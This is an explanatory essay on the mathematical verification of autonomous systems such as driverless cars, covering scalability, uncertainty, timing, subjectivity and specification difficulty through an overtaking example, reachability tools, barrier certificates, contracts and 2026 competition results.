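# Five obstacles to the mathematical verification of autonomous systems: scalability, uncertainty, time, subjectivity and complex specifications

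## What a verification proof needs, and the five obstacles

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what its designers require. The field took its modern form in the 1960s and 1970s, with the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as a leading figure, and chip makers adopted it well before most of the software industry. *Formal Verification of Cyberphysical Systems* (Michael, Drusinsky and Wijesekera, 2021), a written roundtable with seven experts, attributes the chip makers' early adoption partly to Intel's charge of 475 million dollars over Pentium processors with a fault in their division circuit that ordinary testing had trouble finding.

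Autonomous systems are a newer and harder target for verification. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, defines them as systems that are told what to achieve and decide how to do it. The paper classes a robot in an assembly plant as merely automated, even if it is intelligent, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. A driverless car on a public road doesn't have such controlled surroundings. It is also a cyber-physical system, in which software is coupled to physical processes through sensors and through actuators such as brakes and steering.

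There are five obstacles to a proof about such a car. The car can get into more situations than any computer can examine (scalability), its surroundings are only partly known (uncertainty), and its correctness depends on when things happen (time). People also disagree about what it should do (subjectivity), and even what they agree on is hard to write down correctly (complex specifications).

### System, environment, property

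A verification proof concerns three mathematical objects. S is a model of the system. E is the environment model, a description of everything outside the system that the proof assumes. Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the property that the system should have. The claim to prove is

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

or in words: S, running together with E, satisfies Φ.

In its simplest form, a model is a set of states, some of them starting states, with a rule for which state may follow which. A behaviour is any sequence of states that begins in a starting state and obeys the rule. The claim is true when every behaviour that S and E can produce together satisfies Φ. A single behaviour that violates Φ, called a counterexample, refutes the claim.

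*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) covers both verification and synthesis, a more ambitious use of the same three objects. The engineer leaves the control strategy open, and a program searches for one that guarantees Φ. The program returns either a strategy or evidence that none exists.

People start with a requirement, usually a sentence in ordinary language, and somebody has to rewrite it as the specification Φ, which must be precise enough to check with mathematics or a program. The formula also doesn't include the physical machine, so a proof about S applies to a real car only as far as S resembles the car and E resembles the road. Dimitra Giannakopoulou of NASA, one of the experts whom Michael and colleagues questioned, considers this match between physical models and the world the key issue in verifying cyber-physical systems. She calls it "an art" to choose a model simple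 enough to analyse and still detailed enough for safety.

### An automated car overtakes

Suppose an automated car is driving on a two-lane British road, where traffic keeps left. The requirement to verify comes from Rule 163 of the Highway Code, the UK's official guide for road users, which says that a driver who has overtaken should "move back to the left as soon as you can but do not cut ...".

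The model has three cars: the automated car A, the slower car B that it overtakes, and an oncoming car C. A state consists of their positions along the road (x_A, x_B and x_C, in metres), their speeds (v_A, v_B and v_C, in metres per second) and the lane that A is in. At the start, A has just pulled out into the right-hand lane, g metres behind B, and C is D metres away. A's software will steer it back once it is d metres in front of B. For simplicity, the cars are points, their speeds are constant and lane changes are instantaneous.

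A gains on B at v_A − v_B metres per second, so it needs (g + d) / (v_A − v_B) seconds in the right-hand lane. Over that time A and C approach each other at v_A + v_C. A is back in its lane before C arrives exactly when

(v_A + v_C) · (g + d) / (v_A − v_B) < D.

In an invented but plausible example, A drives at 25 m/s (about 56 miles per hour), B at 15 m/s, and C at no more than 25 m/s. A starts 30 metres behind B and 260 metres from C, and moves back into its lane when it is 20 metres ahead of B. This takes 5 seconds, in which A and C together cover at most 250 metres, leaving at least 10 metres between them. Here S is A's motion and its rule for moving back, and E is the assumptions that B holds its speed and that C never exceeds 25 m/s.

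Φ has to describe behaviour over time, and for that purpose logicians use temporal logic. Its two basic operators are G, "always", and F, "eventually". At a given moment of a behaviour, G p is true if p is true then and at every later moment. F p is true if p is true then or at some later moment. With an arrow for "if … then", a first attempt at Φ joins three formulas:

- G (A is in the right-hand lane → C has not reached A), which rules out a head-on crash;
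- G (A moves back → x_A − x_B ≥ 20), for "do not cut in";
- G (A is in the right-hand lane and x_A − x_B ≥ 20 → F (A is in the left-hand lane)), for "as soon as you can".

### Ways of finding the proof

Model checking is the most automatic method. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon (2020) explains that the engineer supplies a model and a property, and the program, without further help, either confirms that the model has the property or returns a counterexample. If the model is finite, the program can in principle do this by checking every state the model can reach. Dixon applies the method to a robot's decision-making and leaves out low-level movement control. For the overtaking car, that would mean checking the decisions to pull out and move back while assuming that the steering works.

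In theorem proving, a person and a program build a proof step by step from axioms. The result can cover infinitely many cases. The inequality above is a small theorem of this kind, since it holds for all speeds and distances as long as A is faster than B. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) singles out KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University, among the tools for cyber-physical systems. Klaus Havelund of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, another member of the 2021 roundtable, says that theorem provers take considerable manual effort even for smaller models.

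Reachability analysis suits models in which quantities vary continuously. The program computes the reachable set, the set of all states that the system can enter from its allowed starting states, and checks that it contains no forbidden state. If C may drive at any speed up to 25 m/s, then after 5 seconds it can be anywhere from 135 to 260 metres along the road from where A pulled out. A is at 125 metres by then, so the two have not met. With realistic tyres and steering, nobody can compute such sets exactly in practice, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* explains that tools compute a larger set instead. The method remains sound, meaning that it never declares a property proved when the model violates it, because any crash in the true set would also be in the larger one. But the tool may warn of crashes that could never happen.

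For many interesting kinds of system, the general verification problem is undecidable, which means no program can settle every instance of it.

### Why not just test?

Luckcuck (2020) remarks in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that practitioners of formal methods often have to explain why anyone should use them. Dijkstra gave the classic answer that testing can reveal faults but can never show that there are none. A proof covers all the behaviours of the model, not just those that were tested. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) also distinguishes verification from testing by its exhaustiveness.

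For rare accidents the difference is large. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring a car to have fewer than one accident per million hours on major roads in daylight, and point out that gathering the statistics would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, a fleet must drive about three million hours without one before its makers can be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target. A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years, and after a change to the software the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence.

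A proof takes Φ and E as given, so it cannot show whether they are right. Engineers therefore separate verification from validation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a survey by a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes verification as helping to answer whether engineers built the system correctly given its specification, and validation as asking whether they built, or asked for, the right system. A car that never overtakes satisfies all three formulas above and so passes verification, but it would fail validation because passengers want it to overtake slow vehicles.

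### Where the obstacles enter

The overtaking proof took a few lines because the model is tiny. With positions to the nearest metre on a 500-metre stretch, whole-number speeds from 0 to 30 m/s and two possible lanes for A, a model checker going through it state by state would face about 7.4 trillion states. One more car would multiply that number by 15,500. Specialists call this growth state explosion. The scalability obstacle is the difficulty of computing the answer, even when S, E and Φ are beyond dispute. It is worse for methods that need the whole system in one model, a requirement that *System Design in the Era of IoT* names as a key limitation of automated verification.

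Uncertainty lies in E. If the oncoming driver is doing 30 m/s, A and C need 275 metres but have only 260, so they collide after about 4.7 seconds. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions was false. The model has a variable for C's speed, so an engineer can check what happens when it is higher. Leahy and colleagues worry more about "unknown unknowns", the things that no designer thought to put into the model. A tractor pulling out of a field between A and C would be one. They class this as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance variation with known probabilities.

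If every driver behaves as assumed but A's computer issues the command to move back 0.3 seconds late, A is in the right-hand lane for 5.3 seconds. The two cars then need up to 265 metres and can crash, even though the decision to move back was right. Delays like this make time an obstacle in S, because real software takes samples, computes and waits. Time is also an obstacle in Φ, because the F in the third formula has no deadline. A car that stays in the wrong lane for ten minutes after passing B still satisfies "eventually" as long as it moves back at some point.

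Subjectivity concerns the choice of Φ. A passenger in a hurry may find 20 metres ample, but the driver of B, who covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, may consider it cutting in and want two seconds, or 30 metres. With d = 30, A needs 6 seconds and up to 300 metres of road, so the manoeuvre that was provably safe with d = 20 now ends in a crash if C comes at full speed. To satisfy B's driver, A would have to stay behind B. Computation cannot determine which distance is right. Leahy and colleagues observe that an autonomous system in the open world brings in many more interested parties, including users, bystanders and regulators, and that behaviour that people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to state as a requirement.

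The obstacle of complex specifications is that even if everyone agrees on 30 metres and a deadline of two seconds, somebody still has to write Φ, and it is easy to get wrong. If a second slow car is 60 metres ahead of B and the road is clear, a sensible driver stays out and passes both, but the third formula with its deadline requires A to pull in between them. An exception for that case needs a definition of when the next car is close enough to matter, and another of when the oncoming lane is clear enough. Knut Åkesson of Chalmers University, also a member of the 2021 roundtable, reports from work with industrial partners that when a tool finds a violation, the mistake is often in the formalised specification rather than the implementation.

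### Other ways of dividing the problem

The division into five is one grouping among several. The Verification of Autonomous Systems Working Group (2014) concluded that existing tools fall short because of uncertainty, complexity and unstructured surroundings. Fisher (2021), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, lists autonomy itself, uncertainty, the need to verify why a system makes its decisions as well as what it does, and the limits of checking a system while it runs. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) identifies three concerns that autonomy adds: whether the system acts for people's benefit as well as reliably, the mixture of models and techniques that engineers must combine, and the many disciplines that have a stake in the result.

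Two other lists are more closely comparable to the five obstacles. The Future of Life Institute lists five principles from earlier research on verifying AI systems. Leahy and colleagues name only two challenges, uncertainty and context, by which they mean the legal, ethical and social circumstances in which a system makes decisions.

| Obstacle | Nearest principle in Future of Life Institute | Nearest challenge in Leahy and colleagues |
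|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Abstractions of learned components; new verification engines | None |
| Uncertainty | Introspective environment modelling | Uncertainty |
| Time | Verification at run time, in part | None |
| Subjectivity | None | Context |
| Complex specifications | End-to-end specifications; specification mining (inferring properties from recorded runs) | Context, in part |

One principle, randomised methods for generating realistic data, concerns people who train and test machine learning systems and has no counterpart among the five obstacles. The gaps in the other direction are more informative. Neither list has a heading for time, which is a real omission for cars, given the effect of 0.3 seconds described above. The 2014 working group did agree that specifications need to be "defined temporally", but by this it meant that some apply to a single errand (fetch ice cream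 instead of milk) and others apply permanently (don't run over people). Subjectivity appears under context in the 2024 paper but not among the five principles, which cover how to state a specification but not whose specification it should be.

### Older than autonomy, or made worse by it

Most of these obstacles are older than driverless cars. Chip designers and software engineers had long dealt with state explosion, and autopilot builders already had to consider timing. Specifications also took a lot of work. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) reports a case study that took its requirements from US federal aviation regulations. The team spent most of its time working out the properties, formalising them and writing down assumptions about the physical environment, while the automated check took the least time. Scalability was still a problem, because the tools could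 not handle 6 of the 20 requirements whole and the team had to split them up by hand.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) reaches a similar view about specification in general. It argues that many of the difficulties also arise in other systems, but that autonomy makes them worse because autonomous systems run for a long time among people whose behaviour designers can hardly foresee. That seems right, though autonomy does not worsen all five obstacles to the same degree.

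Autonomy worsens the obstacle of uncertainty most directly, because engineers can't fence off a road the way they can fence off an assembly robot. Learning adds to the uncertainty. According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a proof relies on knowledge about the system and its surroundings that changes while the system runs, so a proof made at design time is likely to be insufficient.

Autonomy makes subjectivity a different kind of obstacle. Designers have always had to respect law and ethics, but according to Leahy and colleagues, designers used to settle such matters at design time, outside the verification process. Whether an autonomous system behaves lawfully or considerately depends on what it decides in each situation, so engineers have to turn those expectations into properties they can check.

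Specialists disagree on which obstacle matters most. Rozier (2016), who works on aerospace systems, calls specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck". Havelund puts the algorithmic difficulty of verifying large systems first and writing specifications second. Corina Pasareanu, who works with NASA's software engineering group, names neural networks, which are hard to specify and to verify. Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley lists several obstacles, starting with modelling complex environments, and does not pick one. Oleg Sokolsky of the University of Pennsylvania regards the amount of computation required as a fundamental obstacle and would rather have designers build systems that are easier to verify. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each of them verifies, since a flight controller and a neural network that recognises pedestrians are difficult to verify for different reasons.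 More recent work has not settled the question. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report from June, still lists uncertainty, scalability, useful abstractions and even the definition of the properties of interest among the open problems.

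## Scalability: too many states and too many dimensions

A system of 20 components with 10 states each can be in 10²⁰ different states. A program that examined a billion states per second would take about 3,200 years to examine them all, and adding one more component would increase that to 32,000 years. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, writes that scale is almost always the reason these methods have had so little practical impact.

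Exhaustive search is infeasible at this size, so every practical method has to leave something out without missing a violation. For discrete systems, specialists mainly use symbolic methods, abstraction and the removal of equivalent cases, but continuous motion needs different mathematics.

### Describing many states at once

Symbolic methods describe a whole set of states with one formula. The short formula "component 1 is in its failed state" covers 10¹⁹ of the 10²⁰ states above. A common way to store such a formula is a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions whose repeated parts have been merged.

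Suppose a car has 20 pairs of sensors, each with a camera and a radar, and must stop if both sensors in any pair have failed. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations of working and failed sensors. A diagram that checks one sensor at a time can identify every combination in which the car must stop with 42 nodes, if it checks each camera directly before its radar. If it checks all 20 cameras first, it needs about 2.1 million nodes, because every combination of failed cameras needs its own branch.

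According to Donaldson, symbolic methods extend the reach of verification by orders of magnitude, but they are brittle, partly because they depend on the order of the questions. No order helps for some functions, the best known being the multiplication of whole numbers. This is a problem for verifying vehicles, since distance is speed multiplied by time.

Many newer tools pass their formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Solvers can be brittle too. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that previously verified code failed verification after small and seemingly unrelated edits. On one of the company's projects, the problem worsened as the code grew and eventually delayed deployments.

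### Throwing away detail, then putting some back

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details that seem not to matter. The overtaking example from the previous section has about 7.4 trillion states. An engineer could record only whether automated car A is in the right-hand lane and whether oncoming car C has reached it, which leaves four abstract states. The abstract model includes a move from one abstract state to another if any detailed state in the first can move to a detailed state in the second. Every real behaviour therefore has an abstract counterpart, so if the abstract model contains no crash, neither does the detailed one.

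This abstraction is too coarse. In some of the detailed states with A in the right-hand lane, C is only a metre away, so the abstract model allows a crash and the model checker returns a counterexample. Counterexample-guided refinement deals with such false alarms in a loop:

1. The program replays the counterexample in the detailed model. If the crash happens there too, it is real and the search ends.
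2. If the crash does not happen, the program looks for a fact that separates the states in which it could happen from those that A can actually get into.
3. The program adds this fact to the abstraction and runs the check again.

A good fact to add here is that q > 5r, where q is the distance in metres between A and C, and r is the number of metres that A still has to gain on the slower car B before it moves back. A gains 10 metres per second on B, while A and C approach each other at 50 metres per second at most, so q shrinks by at most 5 metres for every metre that A gains. A is therefore safe as long as q is greater than 5r, and at the start q is 260 and 5r is 250. With this fact added, the abstraction has at most eight states, and A does not crash in any state it can enter.

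Finding the right fact is difficult. A program might instead rule out a crash after 0.1 seconds, then one after 0.2 seconds and so on, without ever finding the general inequality. Donaldson confirms that the loop can keep producing refinements forever without reaching a proof.

### Skipping equivalent cases

Partial-order reduction avoids checking multiple orderings of steps when one is enough. If 20 components each take one step and no step affects another, the steps can occur in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which together pass through about a million different states. All the orders lead to the same final state, so if the property does not depend on the states in between, the checker can follow a single order and visit 21 states.

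The saving shrinks when the components affect one another, because the order of their actions then matters. This often happens in road traffic, where whether A has cut in can depend on whether B's driver slows down before or after A starts to move back. Donaldson notes that even for systems that suit the method, the reduced number of states usually still grows exponentially with the number of components.

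Symmetry reduction applies when components are interchangeable, as in a swarm of identical robots. If every robot can communicate with every other, the checker can treat states that differ only by swapping robots as one state, which for 20 robots can reduce the work by a factor of up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If the robots communicate in a ring, the reduction is only linear, a factor of about 20. Symmetry reduction doesn't help in the overtaking example because A, B and C have different roles.

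A car's decision software alone may not be too large for these methods. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, the part that makes local driving decisions may start as a state machine with fewer than five states. After engineers patch it for odd situations that turn up in testing, it may become three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which the survey calls almost impossible to analyse or debug. But three machines with 20 states each have only 8,000 combinations, which a model checker can go through in moments. People find such software hard to follow long before it is too large for a computer. The model becomes too large once it also includes the cars' positions and speeds.

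Theorem proving avoids counting states, but it takes a lot of human work. The seL4 operating system kernel, one of the best-known verified programs, has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Re-verifying it after its developers added one new feature took about a person-year. Donaldson uses these figures to show how much work verification took before language models became good at writing proofs.

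### Why continuous motion is harder

Positions and speeds are real numbers, so a moving car has infinitely many states. Dividing the range of each variable into intervals produces a finite grid of cells. Four vehicles with four variables each, such as two coordinates, a heading and a speed, have 16 variables. With 100 intervals per variable, the grid has 10³² cells. It is still coarse, because on a 500-metre stretch of road each cell is 5 metres long, about the length of a car. Halving the interval width for every variable multiplies the number of cells by 65,536.

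Specialists usually model such a system as a hybrid automaton. It has a finite number of modes, such as "following", "overtaking" and "braking", and in each mode, differential equations describe how the continuous variables change. A condition on the variables determines when the automaton may switch modes, and a switch may reset some of the variables.

Reachability (whether an automaton ever enters a forbidden state) is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, because a hybrid automaton can simulate any computer program. One real-valued variable can store a whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, and a few such variables with suitable modes are enough to carry out any calculation. A program that decided reachability could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

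Reachability is decidable for some restricted classes of hybrid automata. In an initialised rectangular automaton, each variable changes at a rate between fixed bounds, for example between 1 and 2 units per second. When a mode switch changes those bounds, it must also reset the variable to a value in a fixed range. Timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, are a special case, and their clocks cause a state explosion of their own. Cars do not fit into the class, because braking lowers the rate at which a car's position changes without resetting the position.

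Undecidability means that a sound tool for general models will sometimes run forever or stop without an answer, though it can still answer a particular question about a particular car. In practice, most tools compute an enlarged reachable set over a limited time.

### Computing a reachable set with zonotopes

The tool needs a kind of set that it can store and update cheaply. Many tools use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all the points

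c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with each β between −1 and 1.

The point c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₚ are the generators. In the plane, two generators that point in different directions give a parallelogram, and each further direction adds another pair of parallel sides.

For example, a car's state might be its position in metres and its speed in metres per second. At the start, the position is 0, give or take 2, and the speed is 25, give or take 1. The set of possible starting states has centre (0, 25) and generators (2, 0) and (0, 1).

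In a linear system, the next state is a fixed matrix M times the current state, plus a disturbance. With steps of one second, M adds the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. To apply M to the whole zonotope, the tool only has to apply it to the centre and to each generator. The centre becomes (25, 25) and the generators become (2, 0) and (1, 1). The second generator now slants, because a car that was faster than expected is also further ahead.

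Next comes the disturbance. Suppose the car may speed up or slow down by as much as 0.4 metres per second squared, at a rate that stays constant within each second. In one second this changes the position by up to 0.2 metres and the speed by up to 0.4 metres per second, so the disturbance is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and one generator, (0.2, 0.4). To add two zonotopes, the tool adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. The car's zonotope now has three generators. After another second the centre is (50, 25) and there are four:

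(2, 0), (2, 1), (0.6, 0.4), (0.2, 0.4).

The first entries add up to 4.8, so after two seconds the car is between 45.2 and 54.8 metres down the road. A similar sum gives the limit of the set in any other direction, which makes it easy to check whether the set touches a forbidden region with a straight edge. The tool enlarges each set a little to cover the moments between steps.

However, the list of generators grows with every step. For a system with two variables, a five-second manoeuvre in steps of 0.01 seconds would end with 502 generators. Tools therefore limit the order of the zonotope, which is the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, by replacing some of the generators with a box that encloses them. The crudest replacement for the four generators above is a box with generators (4.8, 0) and (0, 1.8).

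The box contains every state in the zonotope, so the method stays sound, but its area is 1.9 times the zonotope's. Some of the states it adds are impossible, such as a car that is 4.8 metres further ahead than expected and 1.8 metres per second slower. If a controller sets the car's speed according to its position, these impossible states can affect later steps and eventually cause a false alarm.

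For the four vehicles with 16 variables, a zonotope of order 20 consists of only 5,136 numbers, while the grid has 10³² cells.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing a reachable set. It is a function h that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- h is negative in every starting state;
- h is zero or positive in every forbidden state;
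- h never increases along any behaviour that the model allows.

If all three hold, h starts below zero and stays there, so the system cannot enter a forbidden state. The inequality from the abstraction example gives such a function for the overtaking car, h = 5r − q. At the start, h is 250 − 260 = −10. In a head-on crash, q is zero or less and r is zero or more, so h is at least zero. While A overtakes, 5r falls by 50 metres per second and q falls by 25 + v_C, so h changes at a rate of v_C − 25, which is never positive if C drives no faster than 25 metres per second.

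The proof does not require the position of any car at any particular time. It has no time steps and no error to accumulate, and it does not depend on how long the manoeuvre lasts.

Finding h is the hard part. Programs usually search among polynomials up to some degree, and the number of coefficients to determine grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 4 in 16 variables has 4,845 coefficients, and one of degree 8 has 735,471. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a suitable function may exist outside the family the program searched.

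### How far the tools reached in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. The organisers do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the two tools that competed on linear systems, CORA and JuliaReach. Some of these results are below, with times in seconds.

| Problem | Variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
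|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 1,193 | 3,180 (separate time steps only) |
| Heat spreading through a block | 1,000,000 | no result | no result |
| Vibrating beam, load constant | 2,000 | 37 | 3.7 |
| Vibrating beam, load varies over time | 2,000 | 68 | 869 |
| Randomly generated systems | 500 | 7.8 | no result |
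| Randomly generated systems | 5,000 | 27 | no result |
| Car powertrain with three modes | 51 | 227 | 0.009 |

Handling 125,000 variables is impressive, but the heat problem is unusually easy for the tools. It has no disturbance and no modes, and the tools only have to find how hot the centre of the block gets. CORA could therefore bound a single quantity for the largest block it solved, without storing the full matrix. The full matrix for a million variables would take up eight terabytes.

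The random systems are a better guide to ordinary use than the competition's other problems. Developers often tune their programs to the other problems in advance, but they can't do that for the random systems because the organisers generate them on the competition's server. CORA solved a system with 5,000 variables and five uncertain inputs in 27 seconds. Althoff and colleagues report, as a main observation, that the tools solved much harder random problems than before.

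The number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. A platoon of three vehicles that may lose radio contact at any moment has only a few variables, yet CORA needed zonotopes of order 400 to prove that the vehicles keep their distance, and order 800 for a tighter requirement. In a problem where one spacecraft approaches another, CORA took 11 seconds when the approaching spacecraft aborted at a known time and 239 seconds when it could abort at any time in the first four hours.

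Nonlinear systems are much harder, and most vehicles are nonlinear because steering involves sines and cosines. A common method approximates the equations with linear ones near the current set and adds the error as an extra disturbance. A larger set gives a larger error, which makes the next set larger still. Tools can keep the error small by splitting the set, but halving it along each of n dimensions gives 2ⁿ pieces, so the amount of computation again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

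The companion report by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, covers six tools and seven nonlinear problems, none of which contains a neural network. The problem closest to overtaking is a car that follows a planned path past obstacles and other traffic, modelled with five variables for the car and five for the path. JuliaReach proved the car safe in 32 seconds, CORA in 152 and DynIbex in 573, although JuliaReach's proof covers only disturbances that stay constant over time. The other three tools produced no valid proof. The starting uncertainty was also tiny, with an error in the measured position of at most 0.002, or 2 millimetres if the model uses metres.

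Larger sets of starting states can take far longer to analyze. In a model of enzyme reactions with seven variables, DynIbex took 12 seconds for a small set and 1,820 seconds for one ten times as wide in each direction. JuliaReach handled both in about a second, so the time also depends heavily on the algorithm.

The largest nonlinear problem was a power grid with 15 variables that follow differential equations and 27 more linked to them by algebraic equations. Only CORA solved it, in 299 seconds. Its developers used their knowledge of power grids to split the system into two parts for one step of the calculation. A single nonlinear model of a busy road would reach 40 variables with only four cars of the kind in the path-following problem, each with its planned path.

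Proofs that avoid reachable sets worked very well on some problems and could not be used on others. PRoTECT, a tool that searches for barrier certificates, took 4.4 seconds to prove the enzyme model safe for unlimited time, whichever starting set it used. It could not handle systems that switch modes, and because it accepts only polynomial equations, it could not handle the path-following car either. For a pair of coupled oscillators, it found a certificate that holds only within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷, which is weaker than an exact proof. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds to prove that the total concentration in a chemical reaction stays constant. The same proof covered all three versions of the problem, while the reachability tools had to bound the total separately for each version, which took between 25 seconds and almost two hours each time. But KeYmaera X handled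 only the first 0.1 of 20 time units in the enzyme model, and that took 23 million proof steps.

In *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) judged the results repeatable for both linear tools and for every nonlinear tool except KeYmaera X, which is not on their list.

### Dividing the system with contracts

All of these methods still put the whole system into one model. Contracts allow engineers to verify the components separately. A contract is a pair (α, γ), in which α is an assumption about a component's surroundings and γ is a guarantee about what the component does when the assumption holds. If K, α and γ are sets of behaviours, and K contains the behaviours of which the component is capable, the component satisfies the contract when

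K ∩ α ⊆ γ

or in words: every behaviour of the component that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. If the assumption fails, the component owes nothing.

Suppose the automated car consists of a perception component, which measures the distance to the next oncoming car, and a planner, which decides when to pull out.

- The perception component's contract assumes clear weather and guarantees that the measured distance is wrong by at most 5 metres.
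- The planner's contract assumes that the measured distance is wrong by at most 8 metres and that oncoming cars do no more than 25 metres per second. It guarantees that there will be no head-on crash.

The planner pulls out only if the measured distance is at least 260 metres. It assumes a measurement error of at most 8 metres, so the true distance is at least 252 metres. Overtaking takes at most 250 metres, so the planner satisfies its contract. The perception component guarantees an error of at most 5 metres, which satisfies the planner's assumption. The assumptions about the weather and other drivers' speed remain and become the assumptions of the whole car.

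If the perception component and the planner each have a million states, a global model may have 10¹² states, but two separate proofs cover only two million in total. Separate proofs also reduce the work needed after a change. A new camera with an error of at most 7 metres requires a new proof for the perception component but not for the planner. If the error can reach 12 metres, the perception component's contract no longer guarantees what the planner's contract assumes, and the engineers find this out before the car is on the road.

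Without explicit contracts, components can fail in ways that nobody notices when examining each one separately. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes a self-driving car with three sensible functions. A planner produced the path, a safety system braked hard if the car strayed too far from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. When the car had to turn sharply in front of a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept it from following the path, and it headed for the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which made the steering limit even stricter. The car could stutter in the middle of the junction. Later analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths. In terms of contracts, the planner relied on the car being able to follow any path it produced,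 but no other component guaranteed that.

Contracts can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose one contract says that the camera gives accurate distances if the car steers gently, and another says that the planner steers gently if the distances are accurate. Together, they don't prove that the distances are accurate or that the car steers gently. Both contracts also hold when bad distances cause harsh steering, which blurs the camera image and causes more bad distances, because neither assumption is ever true.

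Engineers can break the circle by proving the guarantees one step at a time. They show that the first measurement is accurate, that the planner steers gently at each step if all measurements so far have been accurate, and that the next measurement is accurate if the steering so far has been gentle. It follows by induction that the measurements are accurate and the steering is gentle at every step. This works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but it can fail for properties that require something to happen eventually. For example, two automated cars that meet at a narrow bridge may each guarantee to cross eventually if the other one does, and both can wait forever without breaking that guarantee.

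A computer can check some contracts. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) restricts assumptions and guarantees to linear constraints. Linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method, can then check whether a component satisfies its contract and whether one contract is at least as strong as another. The paper demonstrates the method by proving a safety property for two vehicles.

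### Can one model cover an open road?

In *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, accepts that the method has been a breakthrough for hardware and software but doubts that it will work for autonomous systems. One of his two reasons is that it needs a global model of the system. Despite intensive research, nobody had found a practical, automatic way to infer the properties of a whole system from those of its parts. According to Sifakis, the design methods that current safety standards require are practical only for systems of up to a few hundred thousand lines of code.

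His second reason is openness. A faithful model has to include every event that could make the system fail, and the number of such events grows rapidly as the surroundings become less controlled. An aircraft and a car might have the same degree of automation, but he considers it impossible to predict all the bad situations that a car could meet. He recommends verifying small systems where this is practical, building larger ones from designs that guarantee certain properties by construction, and leaving the rest to controllers that monitor and correct the system as it runs.

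Part of the reply comes from Sifakis's own work. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) points out that earlier contract methods apply only to systems with a fixed structure, whereas vehicles on a road come and go. The safety argument is that the vehicles' contracts together form an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Earlier results needed a central program to coordinate all the vehicles. The 2024 paper removes the coordinator and argues that it is enough for each vehicle to drive safely in each type of driving situation. If that holds, the amount of verification work depends on the number of situation types, not on the number of cars.

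This answers the first reason well, but only partly. Sifakis was doubtful about *automatic* compositional verification, and with contracts people still have to break the overall requirement down into pieces that fit together. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, verified a system that taxies aircraft and concluded that engineers still need libraries of ready-made models, ways to combine contracts written in different languages, and contracts with probabilities for components that do not always work, such as a camera that is accurate 99 per cent of the time.

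Contracts help less with openness. They sort assumptions by component and show which ones the outside world must satisfy, but they do not ensure that it does. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, supports compositional reasoning but still concludes that an autonomous system's surroundings and goals are hard to bound at design time. In the overtaking example, the contracts above leave two assumptions, about the weather and the speed of oncoming traffic. Neither covers a tractor that pulls out of a field, and checking that the contracts fit together would not reveal the gap.

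## Scalability: neural networks inside the control loop

The contracts in the previous section treated the car's perception component as a box that measures distances with a known maximum error. In a real automated car, that box usually contains a neural network, and another network may decide how to steer and brake. A training program, rather than a programmer, produced each network's rules by adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, until the outputs matched a large set of examples. The parameters include no modes or named quantities from which to build an abstraction.

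A network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

### Why an exact answer can take so long

A ReLU unit is on when it outputs the weighted sum of its inputs (plus any bias) and off when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming can quickly check a property of it. But a network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns cannot occur for any input, but the verification program has to establish that.

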